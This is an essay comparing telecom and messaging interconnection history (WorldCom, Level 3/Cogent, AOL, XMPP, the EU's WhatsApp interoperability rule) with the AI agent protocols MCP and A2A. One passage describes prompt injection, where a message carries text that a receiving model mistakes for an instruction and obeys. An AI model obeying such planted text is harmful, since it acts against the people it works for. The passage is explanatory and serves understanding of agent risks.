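The result depends on the assumption that existing customers cannot leave. Crémer and colleagues concede that this is too strong, but argue that easier switching would not help the small network, because its own customers would be easy to lure away. They had also advised GTE, a rival backbone company, on the merger that prompted the work, which is a reason to examine their assumptions closely, though anyone can check the algebra. For AI agents the assumption could fail badly, because a platform does not have a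 locked-in 70 if its users can move their agents elsewhere in an afternoon.

### Degrading links one rival at a time

The calculation changes when there are several networks. Crémer and colleagues start with four equal backbones, each with a quarter of the users. None gains by degrading its link to another, because it would fall behind the two that were still fully connected to the others. Then two of the backbones merge, leaving one network with 50 per cent of the users and two with 25 per cent each.

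The merged network still has no reason to cut off both rivals at once. The two rivals would remain linked to each other, so every network would reach half of the users and none would have an advantage. But if the merged network cuts off only one rival, it reaches 75 per cent of users, the target reaches 50 per cent, and the other rival reaches everybody. Under some conditions the target then attracts no new customers, and the merged network is better off despite the smaller market.

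The target could try to buy transit from the spared rival. To prevent this, the merged network keeps its link to that rival just large enough for the rival's own traffic, so that adding the target's traffic would clog it. The spared rival also gains customers from the attack, so it has little immediate reason to help the target. It may worry about being attacked next, but Crémer and colleagues argue that its gains bring it closer in size to the merged network and make a later attack on it less profitable.

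Multi-homing gives a small network only limited protection. Users who already belong to both networks can still reach everyone if the link between them deteriorates, so in the model the large network loses less by degrading it and has more reason to do so. Its best target is the rival with which it shares the most customers. Customers who belong to only one network could join another, but the price of a second membership reflects the users whom only that network can reach, so many would not join. The published version, Crémer, Rey and Tirole (2000), also reports that the main results hold with multi-homing. Easy multi-homing by software agents might therefore protect the agents' owners better than it protects a small platform.

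### The WorldCom mergers

Regulators faced the same question in November 1997, when WorldCom agreed to buy MCI for about 37 billion dollars. Each owned one of the four largest backbones. The Commission estimated their combined share of top-level connectivity at more than half. The companies defined the market much more broadly and said they had only 20 per cent of it.

The Commission feared that the merged company would refuse to peer with newcomers, charge existing peers for connection, and target its competitors one by one, starting with the weakest. It could harm them simply by expanding its own network and neglecting its links to theirs, which would soon become congested because traffic was growing so fast. A regulator would find such neglect hard to prove or forbid, and a rule that only required companies to connect would not stop it.

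The Commission cited an episode from early 1997 as evidence that WorldCom was already close to dominance. WorldCom's main Internet subsidiary, UUNet, had tried to stop peering with a number of smaller networks, but gave up after a hostile public reaction. The retreat could equally suggest that UUNet was not yet dominant. The companies also pointed out that many customers bought transit from two backbones and could switch between them. Opponents replied that for many of those customers the two backbones were WorldCom and MCI, so the merger would take away their alternative.

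The American and European authorities allowed the merger in 1998 on condition that MCI sell its whole Internet business, which the British company Cable & Wireless bought for $1.75 billion. WorldCom also had to keep peering with the business for five years. Cable & Wireless sued over how WorldCom had carried out the sale, and WorldCom paid $200 million to settle. WorldCom also required Cable & Wireless to stop saying in public that splitting off an integrated Internet business always weakens it.

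WorldCom tried again in October 1999, with a 129-billion-dollar agreement to merge with Sprint. The Justice Department measured the traffic of the 15 largest American backbones in February 2000. UUNet, WorldCom's backbone, had 37 per cent, even without MCI's network, and Sprint had 16 per cent. Together they would have been at least five times the size of the next largest competitor. The Department argued that backbones of similar size have good reason to connect well, because each risks losing customers by connecting poorly, and that the incentive reverses once one of them far outgrows the rest. It was also worried about new services such as Internet telephony and video conferencing, which needed technical standards beyond TCP/IP. A dominant backbone could offer these services on its own network and decline to make them work with other networks.

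The Department sued to block the merger on 27 June 2000, partly because of its effect on long-distance telephone service. *WorldCom hangs up on EU* (Johnson, 2000) reported that the companies withdrew from the European review within hours. The Commission prohibited the merger the next day anyway. The companies had offered to sell Sprint's Internet business, but InternetNews' *European Commission Blocks WorldCom, Sprint Merger* quotes the competition commissioner, Mario Monti, as saying that it was "completely intertwined" with the rest of Sprint. The companies abandoned the merger on 13 July. The Court of First Instance (2004), a European Union court, annulled the prohibition because the companies had already withdrawn the agreement, and did not rule on whether the Commission's fears were justified.

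Regulators found the theory persuasive in these cases, but the cases cannot show that it was correct, because no company ended up with the half of the market needed to test it. When the court ruled, MCI (2004), formerly WorldCom, said that time had proved its argument that no competitor could exercise sole market power. MCI had an obvious interest in saying so, and the lack of a dominant backbone after regulators blocked one is not evidence that blocking it was unnecessary.

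### Level 3 and Cogent, October 2005

A network with no duty to connect can also disconnect. The backbone companies Level 3 and Cogent peered without payment, but Level 3 complained that it received far more traffic from Cogent than it sent back, and wanted a new commercial arrangement. In a statement that Light Reading published as *The carrier explains its decision to drop its peering relationship with Cogent* (2005), Level 3 says that it gave more than 75 days' written notice and that Cogent refused to discuss other terms. Level 3 cut the link on 5 October 2005.

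According to Light Reading's *Level 3, Cogent Kiss & Peer Up*, millions of users on both networks lost access to part of the Internet. Customers who relied on Level 3 alone could not reach those who relied on Cogent alone. Both companies still used TCP/IP, and other networks had links to both, but a peering agreement does not oblige a network to carry traffic between two others. Cogent offered a year's free service to anyone who had only a Level 3 connection, according to a notice that a customer copied to the NANOG mailing list for network operators.

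Edward Markey, a member of the US House telecommunications subcommittee, said the federal regulator must be prepared to act (eWeek, *Clash Between Internet Networks Leads to Plea for Federal Help*). Level 3 soon restored the link, at first only until 9 November so that users could make other arrangements. After three weeks of talks, the two companies settled the matter themselves by signing a modified agreement, which set a penalty for lasting traffic imbalances and required notice before any future disconnection.

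The quick repair fits the theory that neither of two comparable networks can gain much from a long separation. The dispute also shows how much customers had to depend on the companies' goodwill. Level 3 had notified Cogent, but said that users had apparently heard nothing. If the café's agent and the roaster's agent were on different platforms, their owners might not learn of a dispute between the platforms until coffee deliveries stopped.

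### Open links and concentrated traffic

The hierarchy that worried regulators in 2000 has since loosened. Besen and Israel (2013), two economic consultants, describe its change into a "mesh", in which many more networks peer directly instead of paying a few backbones at the top. This gives some support, at least for backbones, to MCI's claim that the market was changing too fast for anyone to dominate it.

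But a shared protocol does not limit how much traffic one company attracts. It may even help the largest services grow, because it lets a company reach users on every network without buying a backbone. Crémer and colleagues noticed in 1999 that America Online, with 16 million subscribers, could make the backbones compete for its business. BEREC found in 2017 that video streaming was the main reason traffic was still growing. In the 2014 exchange with Woodcock, another network operator cited reports that Netflix accounted for about a third of Internet traffic. A company of that size has bargaining power that a count of handshake agreements does not measure.

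APNIC's *Reflections on a transforming interconnection ecosystem* (2026) reports that some people in the industry now say traffic is moving away from public exchange points. Luciani and Souter (2026) argue in *Peering market at a glance* that peering is changing, not declining, and that the usual figures for exchange points, such as their number of members, are a poor guide to the change. Both work for an exchange-point operator, so they have a stake in the answer. An exchange point can measure only the traffic that passes through its own equipment, so if more traffic moves to private links, outsiders will find it harder to tell how much of it belongs to a few companies.

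TCP/IP does not stop thousands of separately owned websites from renting servers from the same cloud company. Sharing a host exposes them to correlated failure, even if many independent networks connect to that company.

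## Messaging services that stayed apart

Anyone with an email address can write to anyone else who has one, whichever companies run their mail. Instant messages travel over the same Internet, yet in most of the world a WhatsApp user cannot write to someone who has only Signal or Telegram. Network effects are strong in messaging, since an app is of little use to someone whose friends all use another. Even so, the main services have stayed largely unconnected since the 1990s.

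### AOL shuts out its competitors

America Online (AOL) was the largest American Internet provider when it released its free Instant Messenger in 1997. Two years later Microsoft released a messenger that could log in to AOL's system and reach its users. AOL changed its servers to keep the program out, Microsoft changed the program to get back in, and after some months of this Microsoft gave up. By January 2001 AOL had 180 million messaging users worldwide. It was still blocking messages from other services, citing network security and subscribers' privacy, according to Next TV's *AOL-Time Warner Deal Closes*. Those concerns may have been sincere, but blocking also protected AOL's lead, just as refusing a link protects the premium of a network with 70 users.

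AOL was then merging with the media and cable company Time Warner, and the merger needed approval from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Microsoft and the Internet provider Excite@Home pressed the FCC to make AOL open its messenger. The FCC's chairman, William Kennard, was most concerned about AOL's database of users' names and whether they were online. He compared it to a system of phone numbers that every messaging company needed, IT World Canada reported.

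The FCC's condition was much narrower than Microsoft wanted. It covered only "advanced IM-based high-speed services", such as video messaging over Time Warner's cables. AOL could offer these only after it adopted a common standard for exchanging messages with other companies' servers, signed agreements with competitors, or proved that the market had changed. AOL could keep the text service that people were already using closed. One commissioner, Gloria Tristani, had argued for stronger terms, according to IT World Canada's *FCC focuses on instant messaging in merger approval*. Another, Michael Powell, thought even these terms were unjustified. Datamation quotes his complaint that AOL had to offer interoperability for a product that "does not as yet exist".

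The condition never produced a link between AOL's messenger and a rival's, because AOL could comply by not offering video. In April 2003 it asked the FCC for relief. By then Microsoft and Yahoo had added video to their own messengers, according to InternetNews' *AOL Asks FCC to OK Video IM*. AOL put its market share at 61.5 per cent at the time of the merger and about 58.5 per cent in February 2003. Supporters of the petition argued that a market tipping towards AOL would not have left room for two growing competitors. The two dissenting commissioners replied that AOL still had more users than all its competitors combined, Tech Monitor reported. They also held that a slight loss of share was not the "clear and convincing evidence" that the FCC had demanded in 2001. The FCC, now chaired by Powell, voted 3–2 to lift the condition, according to the Associated Press' *FCC to allow AOL to add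 video features to instant-messaging software* (2003).

Both sides were partly right. AOL was still dominant in 2003, but it later lost the market without a regulator opening its network. AOL closed Instant Messenger in 2017.

### Why a second app was enough

AOL's users could try a competitor without leaving AOL, because a second messenger was a free download, whereas a second telephone in Louisville had meant a second subscription. From 2000, a program called Trillian let people use their AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo accounts in one window, though AOL also tried to block that. Smartphones made adding a second service even easier. WhatsApp identifies people by phone number, so new users can immediately see which of their phone contacts have it.

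In the example of networks with 70 and 30 users, a link adds 4,200 to the users' total value if nobody holds a second membership. Now suppose that a second membership costs 5 instead of the 50 assumed earlier. All thirty members of the small network then join the large one too, at a total cost of 150, and everybody can reach everybody. A link would only save those thirty people the 150, so users would have little reason to push for one.

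The large network keeps an advantage even when a second membership costs little, because it still reaches everyone on its own. But the low cost lets a newcomer with a better product grow, because people can use it with a few friends and keep the old app for everyone else. At a cost of 5, hardly anyone bothers to cancel the app they use less.

### XMPP and Google Talk

Open federation would have linked messaging services the way email providers are linked, with independently owned servers passing messages to each other under common rules. The main attempt began in 1999 with Jabber, a free messaging system. The Internet's standards body adopted Jabber's rules in 2004 as XMPP, the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol. Each user had an address like an email address, and the sender's server used the second half of the recipient's address to find the recipient's server and send it the message.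 Any company, university or hobbyist could run a server.

Google built its messenger, Google Talk, on XMPP in 2005 and opened it to other servers in January 2006. Katz and Shapiro's model would predict this, because Google was a latecomer with few users to protect and could reach many more by connecting. The same year, Microsoft and Yahoo, which both trailed AOL in the United States, linked their messengers by private agreement. They ended the link in 2012.

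The larger services used the XMPP protocol but did not federate. From 2010, Facebook let people use XMPP programs to reach its chat, but it did not exchange messages with other servers. WhatsApp based its internal system on a modified version of XMPP and did not let outside programs or servers connect. The owners could have connected these services with modest effort but chose not to.

Google withdrew from the standard in stages after it introduced Hangouts, the successor to Talk, in May 2013. It said that the standard held back new features and that few large companies had opened their own services in return. Microsoft had just let users of its Outlook.com mail service chat with Google's users, without offering Google the same access. Outside servers had also been sending spam. A year later, many independent operators began to require encrypted connections between servers. Google's servers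 did not support them, so those operators' users could no longer reach people still using Talk.

Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messenger Signal, argued in 2016 that federation made this kind of stagnation hard to avoid. A company that owns both the servers and the app can change both with one update. In a federation, a new feature works reliably only after many independent operators and programmers have adopted it, and XMPP users could not be sure that a friend's program would handle a picture or a video call. In April 2016, WhatsApp finished giving a billion people end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message. Most email still lacks it. Email is also the best reply to Marlinspike, because it still reaches almost everyone despite having hardly changed in decades. Federation seems to suit a service whose basic functions are settled.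 Those of messaging were still unsettled in 2013, as those of AI agents are now.

### What European law requires

The European Union has tried to connect messaging services by law. Article 7 of its Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers, companies that the European Commission has formally designated, to make their messaging services work with those of any competitor that asks, free of charge. The usual thresholds for a service are 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission has designated only two messaging services, WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, both owned by Meta.

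Apple's iMessage avoided designation after the European Commission investigated and accepted that businesses did not rely on it as an important way to reach customers (Bourreau and Krämer, 2026, *Horizontal Interoperability of Social Networking Services*). The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) says Gmail and Outlook.com also avoided designation, partly because email already runs on open standards.

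The duty covers basic functions and grows in stages:

| Function | Date set for WhatsApp | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one messages | March 2024 | Open since November 2025 |
| Group chats | September 2025 | Open since 4 December 2026 |
| Voice and video calls | September 2027 | Not yet open |

Meta must publish an offer by the deadline, but a link also requires a competitor ready to use it, so the gap between the dates does not by itself prove a breach.

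Article 7 also requires a link to preserve the level of security that the gatekeeper gives its own users, including end-to-end encryption. This rules out the simplest kind of link, a server that translates between the two services, because the server would have to decrypt the messages. Both apps must therefore use compatible encryption. Meta asks partners to use the Signal protocol, as WhatsApp does, or to show that their own encryption is as strong. Meta (2024) promised to keep its privacy guarantees only "as far as possible". Encryption protects a message in transit, but Meta does not control what another company's app does with the message after decrypting it.

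### Who has connected to WhatsApp

In *Messaging Interoperability* (2025), Meta announced two start-ups as WhatsApp's first partners: BirdyChat, a messenger for work, and Haiket, which specialises in voice messages. In December 2025, Bourreau and Krämer found that both were still only taking names for a waiting list. A reviewer for Digitec, a Swiss online shop, pointed out that WhatsApp turns third-party chats off by default. A BirdyChat user can therefore write only to WhatsApp users who have turned them on.

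Stan (2026) reports in *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app* that BirdyChat, now called Balsio, is the only service connected to WhatsApp's group chats. A film crew using Balsio can now include a sound engineer who uses WhatsApp. According to GeekRadar's *WhatsApp opens group chats to Balsio in Europe. Here’s what members share* (2026), both sides must opt in, and Balsio caps a mixed group at 20 people. Members cannot make calls, and Balsio's users can receive voice notes but not send them. Everyone in the group can see the others' phone numbers or email addresses, even if they have never been in touch.

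No major messenger has connected to WhatsApp. Signal and the Swiss messenger Threema have both refused, saying that a link would lower their privacy standards. Signal keeps very little information about who talks to whom, and could not promise the same for conversations that pass through WhatsApp. Privacy is the main selling point of both services, and most of their users can also open WhatsApp when they need it, so the two have less reason to want a link than Katz and Shapiro would expect of small networks.

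Neither Meta nor the Commission has published usage figures. Fyello Productivity's *Balsio* page in Apple's app store shows a single rating, but that is weak evidence of low use because few people rate apps and Apple counts ratings by country. The Commission's staff wrote in April 2026 that the two launches confirmed demand for interoperability, but it was too soon to judge the effect of Article 7. The launches are better evidence that two start-ups wanted access to WhatsApp's users than that those users wanted the start-ups' services. The staff advised against extending the rule to social networks for now, after a study found mixed demand.

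Europe's telecoms regulators blame the slow start partly on Meta's poor technical work and partly on the narrowness of Article 7. Their March 2025 review of Meta's terms found that users could not edit or delete messages across the link, or search for people on the other service. Bourreau and Krämer expect such gaps to persist under any version of the rule, because messaging companies keep adding features and each one reopens the question of what the link must support. The gatekeeper also has little incentive to make the link work well. People will keep WhatsApp as long as the link is worse than WhatsApp itself.

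### Agents that join every network

Bourreau and Krämer also argue that multi-homing, or using several services at once, can take the place of a mandated link. A new service can attract people who keep their old one, and a link might even entrench the dominant network, because people who can reach everyone from it have less reason to try another. Amazon, Apple and Google are among the organisations that supported the project. Bourreau and Krämer write about people, but the argument looks stronger for AI agents. A person gets tired of checking five apps, while a café's agent could hold accounts on fifty marketplaces and check each of them every minute. If joining a marketplace takes almost no effort, linking the marketplaces saves very little, and they could stay apart without cutting anyone off.

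Limited attention is only one obstacle to joining a network, however. A marketplace may charge a fee or require a deposit and proof of identity, and a roaster with 500 good reviews on one site starts with none on the next. The owner of a network can also refuse to admit agents, as Meta did with rival AI assistants on WhatsApp until the European Commission ordered it in June 2026 to let them back in.

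A more basic objection is that an agent on every network becomes a link between them. Trillian only displayed messages from several services side by side, and nothing crossed from one to another unless a person passed it on. An agent can read something on one network and act on it in another. Suppose a false report of a failed coffee harvest appears on marketplace A. Agents that trade on both A and B see it and buy up beans on B, and agents that trade on both B and C react to the higher price and buy on C. The marketplaces have no agreement and exchange no traffic, but the false report on A has affected trading on B and C. These two steps could take eight hours if the traders were people who checked each site every four hours, but they take about two minutes with agents that check every minute.

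The danger depends on what the agents are allowed to do without approval. An agent that reports the price and waits for the café's owner to decide leaves about as much slack as before, while one that can spend money by itself removes that slack.

Such links are also harder to govern than a negotiated connection. Meta and Balsio know that their link exists, can limit what it carries and can shut it off. The operators of A and B would have to work out which of their thousands of customers also trade elsewhere, then block them one at a time. The company that makes the agents is better placed to act. If most cafés reach every marketplace through its agent, it can stop their buying everywhere at once. In normal times, it can also decide which marketplaces get their orders.

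## MCP and A2A, the common protocols for AI agents

An agent that trades on fifty marketplaces has to find out what each sells and place orders in a form each accepts. Two open protocols are supposed to spare builders most of that work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, links an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, links agents to each other. Both are free for anyone to use, like the Internet's TCP/IP.

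### What MCP does

MCP gives the software around a language model a standard way to find out which operations an outside system offers, call one of them and get a structured answer back (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining MCP*). The café's stock database might offer two operations, reading how many kilos of beans are left and recording a delivery. The café's agent calls the first, gets the answer that four kilos are left and starts planning an order. If the owner later switches to another company's agent, the database can stay as it is.

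The café owns both the agent and the database, so this link doesn't connect it to anyone else's systems. But if the roaster also took orders through MCP, the café's agent could buy beans from it without dealing with another agent. The advertising industry already leans toward MCP. According to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026), the model agents published by IAB Tech Lab, a standards body for online advertising, use MCP as their main route and A2A for conversational queries. Low use of A2A therefore wouldn't prove that companies' agents have few links.

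Anthropic's competitors adopted MCP within months. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, dates OpenAI's adoption to March 2025 and Google DeepMind's to April. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later wrote an extension to the protocol together. Their response was very different from AOL's treatment of Microsoft's messenger, probably because a link to a tool does not give a competitor access to anyone's users. The maker of a stock database wants it to work with every assistant, and each assistant is more useful if it works with the database. A company gives up more by supporting A2A, since it may be helping its customers hand work to a competitor's agent.

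### A coffee order over A2A

In A2A, the agent that requests a task is the client, and the agent that performs it is the remote agent. The café's agent begins by fetching the roaster's Agent Card, a short file at a standard address on the roaster's website. The card names the organisation behind the agent, describes the tasks it accepts, and lists the addresses where it takes requests. It also specifies how callers must prove who they are, for example with a secret key that the roaster has issued to the café or a login verified by a third company.

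The café's agent then logs in and sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data. Suppose it asks for twenty kilos of beans by Thursday. The roaster's agent can reply at once or open a task with its own number, which both sides use to follow the work. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, lists the states a task can be in:

| State | In the coffee order |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The roaster's agent has received the order |
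| Working | It is checking the warehouse and the van |
| Input required | It has quoted $340 and is waiting for the café to agree |
| Authorisation required | It needs proof that the café may buy on credit |
| Completed | It has accepted the order and returned an invoice |
| Failed | It could not finish, perhaps because the van broke down |
| Rejected | It has declined the order |
| Cancelled | The café has withdrawn the order |

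The last four are final, so if the café wants five more kilos after the task is complete, its agent has to start a new one. The invoice is the product of the task, which A2A calls an artifact. The café's agent can keep the connection open until the invoice arrives, check back periodically, or leave an address for the roaster's agent to notify.

### What the agents cannot see

The café's agent has no access to the roaster's model, tools, memory or plans, so it does not learn that the roaster has two tonnes of beans going stale and would have taken $300. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* has, since an early version, aimed to let agents work together without access to each other's internal state. Businesses with opposing interests could hardly deal with each other if their agents exposed this information.

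The same secrecy makes A2A a looser link than a shared memory. Suppose the roaster's agent writes 200 kilos instead of 20. If both agents shared one set of records, the café's agent would treat the wrong figure as its own and might clear space for ten times the coffee. Over A2A, the café's agent receives the figure as another agent's claim, which it can compare with the order it sent. Shared control is an even tighter link, because an owner who runs both agents can give both the same bad instruction.

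But hiding agents' internal workings does not stop them from influencing each other. A message can contain text that the receiving model mistakes for an instruction and obeys, a weakness known as prompt injection. TinyFish notes that security researchers had found this weakness in MCP by April 2025. Agents can also use A2A to reach a shared memory. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a catalogue by the directory APIs.io, includes one such service called emem, where one agent records its observations and others read exactly the same data.

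A2A also does not settle how much time anyone has to step in, since either the café's owner or the café's agent can approve the roaster's price. Ghumare points out that a client's request normally does not return until the task ends or pauses for more information. If the roaster's agent is waiting for an importer's agent, which is waiting for a shipping line's agent, a delay at the shipping line also delays the café. Programmers can switch off this waiting, but it surprises most of them the first time.

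Payments can remove the remaining chance to reconsider. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that the number of MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) able to make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Many of these servers handle cryptocurrency, where a payment may be impossible to reverse. Two agents could negotiate over A2A with plenty of time to change their decisions, then settle through a tool whose payments can't be undone.

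### 1,225 integrations or 50 adapters

Before A2A, companies had to write custom code for every new pairing of agents built on different software (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026). Fifty agents form 1,225 possible pairs (50 × 49 ÷ 2). With a common protocol, each agent needs only one adapter, the code that translates between its own software and the protocol.

| Agents | Integrations, pair by pair | Adapters to one protocol |
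|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 50 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 500 |

The saving shown in the table is too large, because hardly any agent needs to deal with every other agent. A café's agent, for example, has no reason to deal with most airlines. If each of the 50 agents deals with only four others, there are 100 integrations to write, and a common protocol halves the work. If each deals with only two others, the protocol doesn't reduce the work.

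The saving in adapters is a strong reason to have some common protocol but a weak reason to have only one. If the industry splits between two protocols and every agent supports both, the 50 agents need 100 adapters. That is twice as many as with one protocol, but still a small fraction of the 1,225 needed to connect each pair separately.

The record so far is mixed. IBM merged its own agent protocol into A2A in August 2025 instead of competing with it. Advertising, however, has two agent protocols of its own, AdCP and AAMP. *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jochen Schlosser, an executive at the advertising company Adform, sees little use of either. Schlosser estimates that custom connections to the platforms that sell publishers' advertising space take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 using a shared standard. This is one person's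 estimate for one industry, but it concerns real connections and implies that a shared standard would cut the work by a factor of five to seven.

Using a common protocol also means keeping up with its changes. Version 1.0 of A2A, which its developers froze in March 2026, changed so much that Ghumare calls nearly everything in the 2025 guides, including Ghumare's own, wrong in its details. The official toolkit for JavaScript, a widely used programming language, caught up four months later, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*. APIs.io found 36 organisations that still kept their cards at an old address that current clients don't check. Marlinspike thought that federations struggle to make such changes. A2A's developers could still make them, which may mean that few operators yet depended on the protocol.

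### Doing without the protocols

A capable agent can use a website made for people. If the roaster has an online shop, the café's agent can read the page, fill in the form and pay. The roaster doesn't have to publish a card or even know that an agent placed the order. This is slower than a structured request and may fail when the roaster redesigns the page. The roaster may also object to automated customers, and large platforms have gone to court over them.

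Agents that write software can also write their own adapters. In Schlosser's figures, the shared standard saves between 200 and 300 days of work. If agents did the same programming a hundred times faster, it would save two or three days. The argument from 1,225 integrations would then be much weaker, although custom code would still need testing and repair whenever either side changed something. Adapters that are quick to write weaken the case for a common protocol, but they also make it practical to link agents that don't share one.

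The more serious alternative to linking is for a company to do the work itself. A company that can run thousands of agents may have less need for outside firms to check contracts, translate manuals or write software. It would also have full control over its own agents, but not over an outside firm's. CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will run more than 150,000 agents within two years. The forecast may be too high, because the article also cites a survey in which 76 per cent of companies had hit major obstacles in getting agents from trials into full use. In-house agents can replace office work bought from other firms more easily than they can replace goods such as coffee, or services that need a licence or an independent opinion.

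Companies also use A2A internally. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* is an account by engineers at Eon, a cloud data company whose assistant consists of several specialised agents. When three of these agents had to move into separate programs, the engineers used A2A to avoid building a custom interface for each. Eon owns every agent in this production system, but it could connect them to outside agents with little extra work.

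### From company projects to a shared foundation

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies, and in June it gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after widely used open-source software. Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined the project as founding organisations. Google probably had to give the protocol away to get competitors to use it, because companies would have been wary of building on a protocol that Google could change to suit itself.

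MCP also moved to the Linux Foundation on 9 December 2025, when the Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation to hold Anthropic's MCP, OpenAI's AGENTS.md (a standard file of instructions for coding agents) and goose, a free agent from the payments company Block. The new foundation's top tier of members included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A2A moved there on 17 August 2026, which put the two main protocols in the same foundation.

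According to A2A's announcement of the move, neutral governance protects the protocol from "single-vendor constraints". That seems fair, since none of the companies can now rewrite A2A alone, but it is less reassuring to a small firm worried about what the five might agree on together.

### Announced support and measured use

The figure most often quoted for A2A is its number of supporters. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), a press release from April, presents more than 150 organisations as a milestone of the first year. But TinyFish gives the same figure for July 2025, and the announcement of August 2026 repeats it. Either the list stopped growing after three months or nobody updated the count. Either way, the figure counts organisations that have expressed support, which requires no investment.

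Published Agent Cards are better evidence, because someone has to make each one and put it online. The available counts come from two connected sites, API Evangelist and APIs.io. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) reported 65 organisations with cards in August. *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* (2026) reported 226 in mid-September, and the APIs.io catalogue had 421 later that month. In November, *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish* (Lane, 2026) cited 934 cards that met the specification.

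Adoption cannot have grown quite that fast, and the near doubling within September looks more like the result of a wider search than of many new agents. The share of cards that passed the sites' checks also rose from 10 of 65 in August to 160 of 226 in September, but APIs.io admitted that it had graded 52 of those 226 wrongly until that week. Its catalogue still lists one field as a fault, although Ghumare describes that field as the main change in version 1.0. The totals are more trustworthy than the pass rates, and they suggest that several hundred organisations, perhaps a thousand, had published a card by late 2026.

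That is a small number beside the millions of businesses with websites, and some of the cards mean very little. The social network X has a card, but as Lane's title indicates, it comes from a documentation platform, so it is poor evidence that X runs an agent for outsiders to hire. Many of the entries with the most skills in the APIs.io catalogue are small services that sell data or micropayments to other agents. According to a picture in Rijo's guide to A2A, 5 of 22 AI firms use the protocol, but that group is too small to show much about businesses in general, and the result would depend heavily on which firms were included.

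MCP is further along than A2A. TinyFish reports that by December 2025, MCP had 10,000 published servers and its programming kits had 97 million monthly downloads. Automated systems download such kits repeatedly, so the download figure doesn't show how many users MCP has. The AI Agent Index, a 2025 survey of 30 prominent agents, found that 20 supported MCP, including 12 of the 13 made for businesses. Most of the 30 also ran on models from the same three companies, a shared dependence that didn't come from any protocol.

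None of these figures measures work passing between organisations. A2A has no central operator, and an order goes straight from the café's agent to the roaster's, so there is no obvious place to count such orders. The A2A announcement mentions production use in supply chains, finance and mobile platforms, but a supply chain can mean the departments of one manufacturer, and, as Eon's case shows, "production" can mean use within a single company. These limits and Schlosser's remarks about advertising, where computers have traded with each other for years, fit what Reid and colleagues heard in mid-2026, that dealings between separately built agents were still uncommon. Most companies have not yet set up such dealings, although the protocols have made this much easier.

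### Moving an agent's context

Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Notion, a maker of software for notes and shared documents, launched a group called Interoperable Context on 7 December 2026. Context here means what an agent has been given or has learned about how somebody works, such as their preferences, the sources they trust and what a good email looks like. The group's open letter (Interoperable Context, 2026) calls for common formats so that customers can move this context from one AI product to another. The four companies promise to adopt existing standards, such as MCP and AGENTS.md, and to develop new ones where none exist.

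Making context portable is a different aim from linking agents. Suppose the café's owner switches to another company's agent and brings along the list of approved roasters, the spending limit and the instructions for reordering. The old and new agents never exchange a message, so trouble in one cannot reach the other, but the owner can leave the old company more easily. In Crémer and colleagues' model, the large network could profit from a bad link because its existing customers were stuck. Portable context would make an AI company's customers less stuck.

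How much easier it becomes to switch agents depends on what data the companies agree to move. The letter accepts that conversation histories, memories and personalisation may stay private within a product. *輝達聯手微軟與OpenAI 組聯盟制定AI代理資料標準* (葉, 2026) includes memory among the things the group wants agents to share, but the letter is the better guide to what the companies have committed to. A year of accumulated memory may be what makes a customer reluctant to switch, and a company could refuse to transfer it without breaking any promise in the letter.

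葉 also reports Bloomberg's view that success depends on bringing in Google, Amazon and Anthropic. Anthropic's absence is awkward because its protocol comes first on the letter's list of foundations. The issue is becoming more important. Notion's founder, Ivan Zhao, told reporters that in November agents had for the first time produced more of the data on its platform than people had.

In one of the letter's examples, agents do become linked, because a marketing or support team runs several of them from the same knowledge base. If that knowledge base contains a wrong price, all of the agents will quote it, which is a correlated failure. If the agents can also edit the knowledge base, they will pass their mistakes on to each other. Portable context doesn't make agents less separate when people make a one-time copy of it, but it can when several agents keep using the same copy.

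### Where control could gather

Open protocols leave several places where one company could become a gatekeeper, including the directories, or registries, that agents use to find each other. An agent that already has the roaster's web address can fetch the card without anyone's permission. To find a roaster whose address it doesn't have, the agent needs some kind of registry, and A2A does not define a standard way to search one. Telephone companies guarded their subscriber lists for similar reasons, and the FCC's chairman saw AOL's database of names as the key to messaging.

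Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, says that sellers of business software have an obvious interest in defining how registries work. No registry dominates at present. HOL, a company that searches across many registries, counted 104,504 entries in 15 registries in March, and the largest held about 35 per cent of them (*State of AI Agents*, 2026). The total includes MCP servers as well as agents, so it is not a count of agents.

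Even an honest registry has power over those it lists. APIs.io's registry rejects any agent whose card fails its checks, and 53 of the cards it had found in September lacked one required field. It names the fault and invites the owner to try again. But APIs.io had just corrected 52 of its own grades, 46 of which had been too harsh. These errors did little damage because few customers depend on APIs.io to find a supplier. If most cafés' agents searched only one registry, a roaster whose card was wrongly failed could lose its trade without knowing why.

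Identity may matter more than search. A card on the roaster's own domain is reasonable evidence of who runs the roaster's agent, and version 1.0 lets the roaster sign the card cryptographically so that copies passed on by others are hard to forge. The roaster has a harder time finding out who is calling. The AI Agent Index found that only one of its 30 agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests in a way that websites could verify. A roaster getting many fake orders could serve only agents that a well-known company vouches for. This would be sensible for each roaster, but if enough of them did it, that company could decide which cafés' agents got served.

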